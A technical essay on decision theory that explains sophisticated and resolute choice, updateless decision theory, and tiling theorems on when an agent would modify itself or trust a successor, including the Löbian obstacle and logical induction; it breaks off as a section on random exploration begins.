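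Suppose the woman with the two rewards has to choose on day 0 between a savings account and a bond. The account pays 15 on day 12 but lets her withdraw 10 on day 10 instead. The bond pays 12.5 on day 12 and doesn't allow early withdrawal. If she is myopic, she opens the account, intending to wait, and then withdraws 10. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the withdrawal, so the account is worth 10/11 = 0.91 to her. She buys the bond because it is worth 12.5/13 = 0.96.

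The best argument for sophisticated choice is that it is realistic about what the agent will later do. Strotz treated a person's future disobedience as a limit on what he can achieve, like his budget, so a plan that his later self will not carry out is no more available to him than a purchase he cannot afford. Sophisticated choice also never requires an agent to act against the preferences it has when it acts, and the agent can use it even with no way to bind itself.

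The main objection is that sophisticated choice can leave the agent worse off than another agent with the same preferences. The woman gets 12.5 from the bond when she could have had 15 by leaving her money in the account. In counterfactual mugging, a sophisticated agent that cannot commit itself foresees that it will refuse to pay, and Omega gives it nothing.

### Carrying out the plan because one made it

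An agent that makes *resolute choices* carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would now prefer to do something else. A resolute woman opens the savings account, leaves the money there on day 10 and receives 15. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, which doesn't always mean picking the action that best serves them at the time.

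They support this view with cases like Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would receive the money in the morning and could keep it without drinking the toxin. Kavka rules out external incentives and tricks such as hypnosis. Someone who always chooses the best action at the time knows that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing. A resolute person intends to drink, gets the money and then drinks the toxin.

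The main objection to that last step is that by the afternoon the money is already in her account, and drinking would only make her ill for a day. Strotz made the general point in 1955 that it is not rational to follow a plan that is no longer the best one only because it was best when viewed earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no wide agreement that drinking is rational, and for those who find the idea absurd, it counts against the whole theory. Gauthier and McClennen can answer that people who reason as their critics do end up without the million. That is a strong reason to want to be resolute at midnight, but a weaker reason to drink in the afternoon, when the money is safe either way.

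Michael Bratman's version of resoluteness is less demanding. He holds that a rational planner keeps to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and generally avoids departures she will regret once it is over. On this view, the woman should leave her savings alone, because on day 12 she would regret having withdrawn them. The view seems to give no reason to drink the toxin, since nobody would regret staying well. This makes it easier to accept, but for the same reason it gives an agent little reason to pay Omega after heads.

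Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan. Their example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never makes the difference between finishing the memo and not finishing it, so no particular moment is the right one to stop, as long as she stops while there is still time to finish. If she wanted to modify herself to make sure she did, she could make herself stop at any one of many times. Each of these modifications changes a single response, so there is no unique smallest modification that suffices.

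A resolute agent does not need to modify itself to keep its plans, because its policy is already to act on the plans it remembers. But for an agent that is not resolute, becoming resolute is a large modification, because it changes how the agent responds to every plan it might later want to drop. If the woman is worried only about her savings, forcing her response on day 10 gets her the same 15.

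Resolute choice also requires a plan made in advance. The agent in Nesov's story has none, because it hears of the deal only after the coin has landed. To pay, it would have to follow a plan it never made but would have made if it had been told in time, which is very nearly what UDT prescribes.

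## Proofs that an updateless agent has no need to modify itself

An agent that already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to seems to have no use for commitments. Demski and colleagues try to prove this for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). They give four theorems, which they call mathematical sketches, to show that such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. The theorems rest on different assumptions about the world and about how well the agent's separate choices fit together.

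### One response or a whole policy

UDT has two versions. To state them, write EU(o → a) for the utility an agent expects, given that it responds to observation o with action a. The agent calculates this with its *prior*, the probabilities it held before observing anything. The *argmax* of a quantity is the option that makes it largest. UDT 1.0 chooses one policy-point at a time:

response to o = argmax over a of EU(o → a)

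UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

policy = argmax over π of EU(π)

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced UDT 1.0, which treats the physical world as a program that uses the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. When the agent receives an input, it finds every place where the world program calls it with that input, then picks the output that makes the whole program run the way the agent likes best. According to McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent needs a function that gives the probability of each possible run of the world, supposing that the agent returns a certain output for a certain input. In UDT 1.1, the function instead takes a table that lists an output for every input. The agent can then find the best table before it receives any input, and afterwards only has to look up its response. Dai called the function a "mathematical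 intuition" and did not explain exactly how it would work.

*UDT1.01*, the first in a series of posts on making UDT computable, gives an example of the effect of using the prior. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if the house has termites or the owner would respond by paying $100, but not if both are true. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. By the prior, however, an owner who would pay loses $199 on average, $100 from the risk of termites and $99 from paying when the letter arrives, which happens in the 99 per cent of cases without termites. An owner who would refuse loses only the $100, so UDT 1.0 refuses. The evidential agent could gain $99 on average by forcing itself in advance to refuse, but the UDT agent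 would gain nothing by doing so because it refuses anyway.

Both definitions look circular, because the agent's policy depends on expectations about that same policy. Demski and colleagues point out that a program can avoid this circularity by containing a description of its own code. They also stress that an agent evaluating EU(o → a) considers the sentence "I do a" without yet knowing whether it is true.

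### The two-button problem

Dai soon found a problem that UDT 1.0 can get wrong. In Demski and colleagues' version, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second try, and asks again. The agent receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

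UDT 1.1 compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers only one press at a time, so it has to estimate what it does on the other. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 (our figure) to the other press being red, whatever it does now. Red is then worth 0.7 × $5 = $3.50 and green 0.3 × $10 = $3.00, so it presses red. The same calculation leads it to press red on the other try, so it gets $5.

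The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two tries apart. If the tries looked the same, one policy-point would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would compare $10 with $5 and press green.

In a passage quoted in the comments under *UDT1.01*, Dai explained that he had expected the best overall policy to emerge from separate choices, because UDT 1.0 accounts for logical correlations between different instances of itself. This sometimes happens. For example, if pressing green made the agent 60 per cent confident that its other press was green too, green would be worth $6, more than red could ever be worth. But the definition of UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee that the agent has such beliefs.

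*UDT1.01* describes the problem as a game among the agent's possible selves. These selves all have the same utility function because the agent doesn't update on its observations. If it did, each would care only about its own situation. Even with a shared utility function, they can end up in a poor *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Pressing red twice is one, since changing one press to green lowers the payoff from $5 to nothing. A predictor could create many such problems. If it can foresee what the agent would do in four situations, with two actions available in each, it can assign any payoff to each of the 16 combinations. A proof about UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that the agent doesn't face such a problem.

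### When the agent chooses its whole policy

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only a *fairness assumption*, that outcomes depend on what the agent does rather than on how it comes to do it. Demski and colleagues take the idea from Yudkowsky. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk in another direction. A world that punishes agents for being written in C++ rather than Python is unfair. They formulate the assumption in terms of effective policies, which contain no self-modifying actions but produce the same outward behaviour:

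*Policy Fairness*: if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then EU(π₁) = EU(π₂).

If a policy π modifies itself, its effective policy eff(π) satisfies eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy and therefore the same value. Theorem 1 follows, because every self-modifying policy has an equally good non-modifying alternative, and UDT 1.1 can't strictly prefer modifying itself. For the robot with the soldering iron, "solder, then c" has the same value as "pretend to solder, then b", because soldering forces b.

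The theorem uses only half of the fairness assumption, namely that the world doesn't reward an agent for the act of modifying itself. If an inspector gave a bonus to every robot with fresh solder on its circuits, the robot would have a reason to solder, and the theorem would fail. If the inspector fined those robots instead, the world would be just as unfair, but the theorem would still hold because the robot would have even less reason to modify itself.

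Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying because a single calculation settles the whole policy, so no earlier self has to decide whether to trust a later one, even if the agent repeats the calculation at every decision. Such an agent is also unrealistic because it would have too many policies to compare. By the formula in *UDT1.01*, an agent with two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps can face 1,023 situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. UDT 1.0 is more promising because it considers each response separately, while still uncertain about its other responses.

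### Assuming that good policies consist of good responses

For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues first rule out coordination problems directly. Write π₀ for the policy the agent actually has:

*Policy Coordination*: if EU(π) ≥ EU(π₀), then EU(o → π(o)) ≥ EU(o → π₀(o)) for every observation o.

In words, if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of the other policy's responses, considered separately, must look at least as good as the agent's. The two-button problem violates this condition. Pressing green twice is worth $10 and pressing red twice is worth $5, but with our figures a single green press is worth $3.00 and a single red press $3.50.

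Theorem 2 combines this assumption with Policy Fairness to show that an agent following UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it strictly preferred a self-modifying action at some observation o. Then π₀(o) would be self-modifying. By Policy Fairness, eff(π₀) is as good as π₀, so by Policy Coordination, eff(π₀)'s response to o must look at least as good as π₀(o). But that response doesn't modify the agent, which contradicts the supposition.

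The proof is valid, but it explains very little about self-trust. It doesn't show why an agent's way of deciding would make its later choices trustworthy, because Policy Coordination assumes that the agent's separate choices already look good to it. Demski and colleagues themselves call this assumption bold and unjustifiable. They want a proof in which the agent reasons about how it will decide.

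### Reasoning about a choice it has not yet made

Theorem 3 proves the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from assumptions that describe such reasoning. Let m be a self-modifying action available at observation o, and m̂ its non-modifying counterpart. By the rule of *Limited Self-Modification*, m forces exactly one policy-point, o′ → f, where o′ differs from o and f doesn't modify the agent.

The theorem compares two descriptions of what the agent might do at o′:

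- The *solo choice*, s, is the action UDT 1.0 picks by considering o′ alone: the argmax over a′ of EU(o′ → a′).
- The *joint choice*, j, is the action at o′ in the best pair of responses to o and o′, when the response to o may not modify the agent: the argmax over a′ of the largest value of EU(o → a, o′ → a′) that any such a allows.

(The names and the letters s and j are ours.) An agent can know that it will do s without knowing which action s is, just as a traveller can decide to buy the cheapest ticket before seeing the prices. So the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle that the earlier self can't predict exactly what the later self will do.

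The four remaining assumptions are as follows, where a always stands for a non-modifying action.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* is the condition that EU(o → m) = EU(o → m̂, o′ → f). Modifying itself gives the agent the same expected utility as going through the same outward motions and then freely choosing the action that the modification would have forced.

*Faith in Joint Argmax* is the assumption that max over a of EU(o → a, o′ → j) ≥ max over a and a′ of EU(o → a, o′ → a′). If the agent knows only that it will make the joint choice at o′, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair of actions would give it. This assumption is strong because the agent must know how good a choice is without knowing what the choice is.

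*Action Coordination*: p(s = j) = 1. The agent is certain that the solo choice and the joint choice are the same action.

*Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: p(o′ → s) = 1. The agent is certain that it will use the rule of UDT 1.0 at o′.

In their proof, Demski and colleagues call the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and the Action Coordination assumption "Weak Action Coordination".

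Suppose the robot can solder at observation 1, which forces b at observation 2, or pretend to solder, or leave the iron alone. Leaving it alone saves a little time. The utilities are invented:

| Observation 1 | b at observation 2 | c at observation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| pretend to solder | 6 | 8 |
| leave the iron alone | 7 | 9 |

The proof starts with the value of soldering and ends with the value of the best non-modifying action. The third column gives each line's value for the robot, if its beliefs satisfy the assumptions.

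| Line | Expression | Robot | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU(o → m) | 6 | where the proof starts |
| 2 | = EU(o → m̂, o′ → f) | 6 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | ≤ max over a of EU(o → a, o′ → f) | 7 | m̂ is one possible a |
| 4 | ≤ max over a and a′ of EU(o → a, o′ → a′) | 9 | f is one possible a′ |
| 5 | ≤ max over a of EU(o → a, o′ → j) | 9 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | = max over a of EU(o → a, o′ → s) | 9 | Action Coordination |
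| 7 | = max over a of EU(o → a) | 9 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Line 2 replaces soldering with pretending to solder and then doing b. Line 3 lets the robot choose a better response to observation 1, and line 4 lets it choose a better response to observation 2 as well.

In lines 1 to 4, the robot considers particular actions at observation 2. Line 5 replaces them with a description, "whatever is best together with my response to observation 1". Line 6 changes this description to "whatever UDT 1.0 picks", which is allowed because the robot is certain that both refer to the same action. Line 7 removes the description. The robot was already certain that it would do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, so learning this can't change its expectations.

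Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the robot's policy alone. Because m could be any self-modifying action, the robot doesn't strictly prefer any of them. If it also followed Hibbard's rule of breaking ties in favour of no change, it would never modify itself.

The conclusion holds approximately if the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* notes that the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once. If the left side of that assumption falls short of the right side by at most ε, the agent can prefer a modification by at most ε. The manuscript also bounds the error in the next two steps. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, whatever the agent does at o, it is 99 per cent sure that s = j, both when it assumes it will do j and when it assumes it will do s. Then replacing j with s changes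 the expected utility by at most 0.02.

### What happens with the two buttons

Suppose that at the first try, the agent in the two-button problem can press green in a way that also forces it to press green at the second. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth as much as pressing green twice, or $10. Pressing green without modifying itself is the counterpart. What the other options are worth depends on the probability that the agent gives to its other press being red:

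| Probability of red on the other try | Press red | Press green | Press green and force green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $4.95 | $0.10 | $10 |
| 0.7 | $3.50 | $3.00 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $10 |
| 0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With a probability of 0.7, the agent strictly prefers to modify itself and would give up to $6.50 to do so. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because Action Coordination fails. When the agent considers the second try alone, it chooses red, which is worth $3.50, over green, which is worth $3.00. When it considers both tries together, it chooses green for both, because that is the best pair.

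One might think that the agent goes wrong only because it is unsure what it will do. But if it reasons further, it will see that its other self does the same sum and presses red. This raises the probability of red, which makes red look even better. At 0.99, the agent is nearly certain of what it will do, and it is right, but it now has even less reason to press green. In the proof, line 5 is worth $10, because the joint choice is green, while line 6 is worth $5, because the solo choice is red. Removing the condition in line 7 then costs only another five cents. Almost the whole difference comes from the step that uses Action Coordination. (We use 0.99 rather than 1 because expected utility given a green press is undefined if the agent considers a green press impossible.)

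Even with Action Coordination, the agent may still prefer to modify itself. If the probability of red is 0.5, both the solo choice and the joint choice are green, and the agent will press green twice. Yet it values pressing green at only $5, so it would still rather force its second press. This happens because one of the other assumptions fails. The agent may not know that it will follow UDT 1.0, or it may not know what UDT 1.0 will choose and so undervalue that choice. If its beliefs satisfied all the assumptions, it would be certain of pressing green again, as in the last row, and would gain nothing by forcing the press.

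In every row except the last, the agent can raise its expected payoff to the full $10 by forcing one policy-point. As in counterfactual mugging, it doesn't need a larger change, such as adopting UDT 1.1.

### Comparing a modification with its own counterpart

Theorem 3 compares a self-modifying action with the best non-modifying action available. Theorem 4, an earlier version in Demski and colleagues' appendix, is stronger because it shows that no self-modifying action is better than its own non-modifying counterpart. The robot would have no reason to actually solder even if it had to move the iron either way.

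The appendix keeps Limited Self-Modification, Fine-Grained Fairness and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, but changes the other two assumptions:

Under *Faith in Argmax*, if t is the argmax over a′ of EU(o → a, o′ → a′) for a particular response a to observation o, then EU(o → a, o′ → t) ≥ max over a′ of EU(o → a, o′ → a′). That is, given its response to o, the agent expects its best choice at o′ to be worth at least as much as any particular action there.

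*Naive Action Coordination* is the condition that p(t = s) = 1 for every non-modifying action a. This means the agent is certain that learning its response to one observation wouldn't change which response to the other observation is best.

The proof keeps m̂ fixed and changes only what happens at o′:

EU(o → m) = EU(o → m̂, o′ → f) ≤ max over a′ of EU(o → m̂, o′ → a′) ≤ EU(o → m̂, o′ → t) = EU(o → m̂, o′ → s) = EU(o → m̂)

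For the robot, the values are 6, 6, 8, 8, 8 and 8. Soldering is worth 6 because it forces b, while pretending is worth 8 because the robot then does c.

Naive Action Coordination is harder to satisfy than Action Coordination. A response at o′ that is best whatever the agent does at o must belong to the best pair, but a response in the best pair may not be best for every action at o. In the two-button problem, the best press is green if the other press is green and red if the other press is red. Naive Action Coordination therefore fails for any prior, whereas Action Coordination holds whenever the probability of red is below two thirds.

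Changing one number in the robot's table shows what the stronger conclusion depends on. Suppose pretending and then doing c is worth 2 instead of 8, and the robot is almost certain that it will leave the iron alone. Its solo and joint choices at observation 2 are both still c, so Action Coordination holds. If it pretended to solder, it would then do c and get 2, while real soldering would force b and give it 6. Soldering is now better than its counterpart, as Theorem 3 allows, but leaving the iron alone is still worth 9. Demski and colleagues considered the version in the main text an improvement.

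### When separate choices fit together

*Tiling Without Omniscience* derives Action Coordination from three more basic conditions. First, a single non-modifying action at o must be best whatever the agent does at o′. Second, the agent's beliefs about its response to either observation must not depend on its response to the other. Third, the action UDT 1.0 picks at o must not modify the agent. Under these conditions the agent's response to o is settled, so choosing the best action at o′ alone is the same as choosing the action that works best with that response.

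The robot's original table satisfies the condition on payoffs because, whatever happens at observation 2, leaving the iron alone is worth one unit more than pretending. The condition on beliefs also matters. In the manuscript's example, the first action at o is worth 0.9 if the response to o′ is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so the first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent believes that the first action will go with the bad response and the second with the good one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the worse action.

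The last condition is harder to accept, because it is very close to what Theorem 3 is meant to prove. If we already know that the action UDT 1.0 picks at o doesn't modify the agent, we hardly need a theorem to show that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself there. This doesn't make Theorem 3 circular, since Action Coordination could hold for other reasons, but the manuscript's derivation gives little independent support for it.

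### Modifying oneself is also evidence

The fairness assumptions concern evidence as well as effects. EU(o → m) is the utility an agent expects given that it takes action m, so it reflects what the agent can infer from taking m about others who reason as it does. Fine-Grained Fairness therefore requires an early modification to provide the same evidence about other agents as the later choice it replaces.

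Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a case where it isn't. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) Alice and Bob each deploy a program that can pay $1 to send the other person $10. Each chooses between a program that never pays and an updateless one, which decides by its deployer's prior. Neither the people nor the programs observe anything about the other side. Two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that her own choice is no evidence about his choice or about what his program will do.

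An updateless program will pay. If it pays, Bob's program probably will too, provided that Bob's is also updateless, so paying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4, while not paying is worth about nothing. Alice, however, expects $5 from Bob's side whatever she deploys, because half the time he will deploy an updateless program, which will pay. Deploying an updateless program herself would cost her $1 and leave her with $4, so she deploys the one that never pays.

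The result would change if Alice believed that Bob would deploy the same kind of program as she did. The updateless program would then be worth −1 + 10 = $9 to her, and the program that never pays would be worth nothing. Finnveden expects that, in general, an evidential agent would want its successor to cooperate with those whose choices correlate with the agent's own, rather than with those whose choices correlate with the successor's. This conclusion depends on his assumption that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. He notes that if Alice and Bob could both see which programs were playing, the updateless program would be much better than the one that never pays.

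Finnveden's Alice isn't updateless when she makes her choice. In the comments on Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader argued that the problem extends to agents that are updateless from the start. An updateless agent's decisions today and tomorrow are different decisions, so they may correlate with different facts. Today's self then has reason to stop tomorrow's self from acting on correlations that today's self doesn't share.

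To see how this affects the theorems, suppose Alice is an updateless agent who will play the game herself tomorrow, and today she can force herself not to pay (this version is ours). Bob is in the same position, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will force himself not to pay. As before, she can't infer anything about Bob from her decision today, but she can infer from tomorrow's decision what he will do if he hasn't forced himself.

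| What Alice does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| forces herself today not to pay | $5 |
| leaves herself alone, and pays tomorrow | $4 |
| leaves herself alone, and decides tomorrow not to pay | $0 |

The top and bottom rows differ by $5, because Alice deciding tomorrow not to pay is bad news about Bob, while forcing herself today not to pay isn't. This violates Fine-Grained Fairness, which requires the two rows to be equal because Alice ends up not paying in both. Policy Fairness fails for the same reason, so the example is a problem for Theorem 1 as well as Theorem 3. Alice strictly prefers to modify herself, since she gets $5 by doing so and $4 by leaving herself alone.

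Demski, who said he hadn't yet worked through the argument, replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, so the useful question is under what conditions a decision theory tiles. He thought that ruling out the counterexample would require assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier modification that forces it. In our version, if Alice forced herself not to pay, that would then be as bad news about Bob as deciding tomorrow not to pay. Forcing herself would be worth nothing, so she would leave herself alone. Demski called this a big assumption, but the kind he would expect to need. Following Yudkowsky, he held that the environment should respond only to an agent's policy, not to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it, and he regarded the difference between acting early and deciding late as a difference in those rituals.

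The reader agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample but didn't want to rely on it in practice. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a far more capable descendant of that AI faces the same decision a thousand years later. The reader would expect the person's decision to correlate mostly with the decisions of other humans and evolved species, and the descendant's decision to correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

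We think the reader is right about this case. The assumption is more plausible for a robot that solders its circuits a second before it would have made the same decision, because both decisions come from nearly the same reasoning. It becomes less plausible the more the earlier and later selves differ, which limits what the theorems can establish about an agent that builds a much more capable successor. But if nobody else reasons like the agent, there are no such correlations that could differ.

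Demski answered that he uses such assumptions as sanity checks. One proves that a decision theory behaves well when the assumptions hold, then checks that it still behaves reasonably when they don't. He would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but still chose its successor sensibly. He thought it quite plausible that UDT needs a more general replacement, though he expected the replacement to need some assumption that rules out this counterexample too.

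By that standard, Alice does reasonably well. She modifies herself because, given what she believes today, doing so is worth a dollar more than leaving herself alone, and she can get that dollar by changing one response.

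## Trusting a later self whose choices cannot be predicted

Theorem 3 assumes the agent knows that its later self will choose well, even if it doesn't know what that self will choose. The theorem doesn't show how an agent could come to know this. An agent that accepts nothing without proof has trouble establishing it even about an exact copy of itself. An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need proof, but if it undervalues its later choices, it may pass up good opportunities or modify itself for no benefit.

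### Agents that act only on proof

Suppose a robot takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. By reading the successor's program, the robot can prove that the successor will do x only if there is a proof that x is safe. To conclude that the successor will do x only if x is safe, the robot also needs to show that if there is a proof that x is safe, then x is safe.

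Anyone who relies on a set of axioms believes that whatever they prove is true, but the robot can't in general prove this about its own axioms. Let T be the robot's axioms and rules of proof, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". By *Löb's theorem*, if T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So the robot can supply the missing step, from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself.

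The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct self-referring sentences of this kind.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | the meaning of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → φ) | T can prove line 1, so a proof of L extends to one of □L → φ |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | proofs of "if p, then q" and of p combine into a proof of q |
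| 4 | □L → □□L | if T proves something, T can prove that it does |
| 5 | □L → □φ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 7 | □L → φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | L | line 7 is equivalent to L |
| 9 | □L | T has just proved L |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

If φ is "1 = 2", a system that could prove "if I prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2. A system that could prove all its own proofs correct could therefore prove any statement, including that every action is safe.

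The robot could avoid the missing step by proving in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, but then it would be doing the successor's thinking for it, which the Vingean principle rules out. The robot also can't show that the successor will never find a proof that some dangerous action is safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that T fails to prove even one would show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

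LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor with the same axioms the *Löbian obstacle*. According to the abstract in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered it when they set up their model in the way they considered most straightforward. A robot can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. If T₁ is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, a robot that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Repeating this gives T₂, T₃ and so on, but each generation must use a weaker system than its parent, so a line that begins with T₁₀ ends after ten successors.

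Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to continue a line of successors. In the first, each system in an endless series trusts the next on the condition that a certain number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each system can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers, which keeps Löb's theorem from applying. But an agent that uses this method's axioms believes that set theory contains a contradiction. The second method adds an unknown number k to the axioms. When a successor proves an action safe for k steps, its parent concludes that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. From outside, we can see that k may be as large as we like, but it is hard to say what k would mean to the agent.

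Forcing one policy-point doesn't remove the obstacle. If the robot can prove a certain response safe, it can make its successor give that response, but it still can't prove the other responses safe, and there are usually far too many to deal with one by one.

### Proving that there will be proofs

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suggests that basic tiling works if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. He says the idea isn't new and links to someone who proposed it thirteen years earlier.

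Here is our own version of such an argument. Call a program *acceptable* if it does no harm itself and approves only successors that T proves acceptable. (The definition refers to itself, as L does, and the same methods make this legitimate.) Let X be a program that does no harm itself and approves a successor only when it finds a proof in T that the successor is acceptable. Then X is acceptable, because we assume its code implies that it does no harm, and its rule for approving successors satisfies the second condition. T can prove that X meets both conditions, so X can approve an exact copy of itself, which can then approve another copy.

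The Löbian obstacle came from a stricter standard, which lets a program approve only successors that *are* acceptable. To prove that X meets that standard, T would have to infer "the successor is acceptable" from "T proves that the successor is acceptable", which is again the missing step.

X can't prove that none of its descendants will ever do harm, because that requires the missing step at each generation. But a person who trusts T can supply those steps. If T proves the successor acceptable, and T is right, then the successor does no harm and approves only programs that T proves acceptable, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation. We think this arrangement suits the robot's designers, since they were relying on T anyway. It is less satisfactory if the robot itself has to be convinced about its distant descendants before it acts.

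Changing the standard is a larger modification than forcing one policy-point, because it changes how the robot responds to every proposed successor that meets the new standard but not the old one, including a copy of itself.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, so it didn't stop Demski and colleagues from proving Theorem 3. But they had to assume Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent not to undervalue its later choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

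Even a sensible agent can fail to meet this condition. Suppose a robot will choose between two moves that are both worth 6, and its estimate of each is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Its higher estimate is then 7 three times in four and 5 otherwise, or 6.5 on average. If the robot has learned from experience that the moves it picks turn out to be worth 6, it expects 6 from "whichever move I pick". But if it looks at the two moves today and one seems to be worth 7, it will want to force that move now, and would give up as much as 1 to do so, even though the modification is worth nothing. The robot should correct its estimate instead of forcing a policy-point, because once it treats an apparent 7 as a 6, it has no reason to force anything.

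The condition does allow *over*estimates. An agent that expects all its later moves to be brilliant meets the condition even if it plays badly. We can therefore use the theorem to predict when an agent will trust itself, but not to judge when that trust is justified.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, since it reasons about the action its own calculation will pick. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a framework that lets a probability distribution describe itself without contradiction, and Demski and colleagues think using it would improve the result. But no real computer could carry out the calculations, so the improved result would still be somewhat unrealistic.

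### Logical induction

An agent that can't predict its later choice is often uncertain only because it hasn't finished a calculation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't handle this kind of uncertainty well. The usual defence of the theory is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This assumes a bookie who knows no more about the world than the agent but sees every logical consequence of what they both know. Against such a bookie, someone who gives each possible value of the billionth digit of pi a probability of 1 in 10 is sure to lose. *Logical induction*, proposed by Scott Garrabrant and others in 2016, is a weaker standard. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market where traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. It requires that no trader with an easily computed strategy can win an unlimited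 amount while risking only a limited amount. An agent that meets this standard may be wrong about pi for a while, but it can't keep making an easily detected mistake forever.

Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling result for an agent of this kind. At each turn, the agent picks whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility. In the long run, it comes to expect at least as much utility from making its own choices over the next k turns, where k is fixed in advance, as from following any easily computed list of actions.

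The proof assumes that the utility the agent expects from "whatever I do" approaches what it expects from the particular action it takes. This is reasonable to expect when the agent is reasoning about what really happened, because traders could profit from any lasting gap between the two. But the assumption must also hold for pasts in which the agent's last few actions had been different. Those pasts never happen, so no bet about them is settled by experience.

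The result also covers only alternatives that the agent can work out in advance, without looking at its surroundings or its own future beliefs. In the cases that matter most for self-trust, the later self or successor is at least as capable as the agent judging it, and the agent can't work out in advance what that later self or successor will do. Another limitation is that utility in this model depends only on the sequence of actions, and a predictor's guess can't vary with the action under consideration, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

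Extending the result to long plans is difficult because small doubts accumulate. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the agent if it works on it for forty days in a row, and nothing otherwise, while giving up at the start is worth 20. If the agent thinks that on each day it has a 95 per cent chance of carrying on, the project is worth 100 × 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13, so it gives up. Forcing its response on one day raises this only to 13.5. It would have to force nine of the forty responses before starting became worthwhile, at 20.4. (The figures are ours.)

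Updateless agents have further difficulties with logical induction. UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to think. Demski and colleagues therefore want the agent to act on what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to. They suggest treating all of the agent's beliefs as its observation, because what it knows depends on how long it has thought as well as on what it has seen. But a statement that lists all the agent's probabilities is much longer than any statement it has given a probability, so the agent has no estimate of how likely it was to reach its present observation.

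In unpublished work, Eisenstat has modified logical induction by adding rules for beliefs about these long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further rules would let them adapt UDT 1.0 and prove a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one yet. If they succeed, a limit of one policy-point per modification would be very tight, because each point would cover a single complete state of belief. An agent that forced its response in one such state would probably never be in exactly that state.

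### Random exploration

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* attempts to prove that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same. At each turn, the agent picks an action and the program that will run next, as in the naming model. The author warns that the proof may have serious problems.

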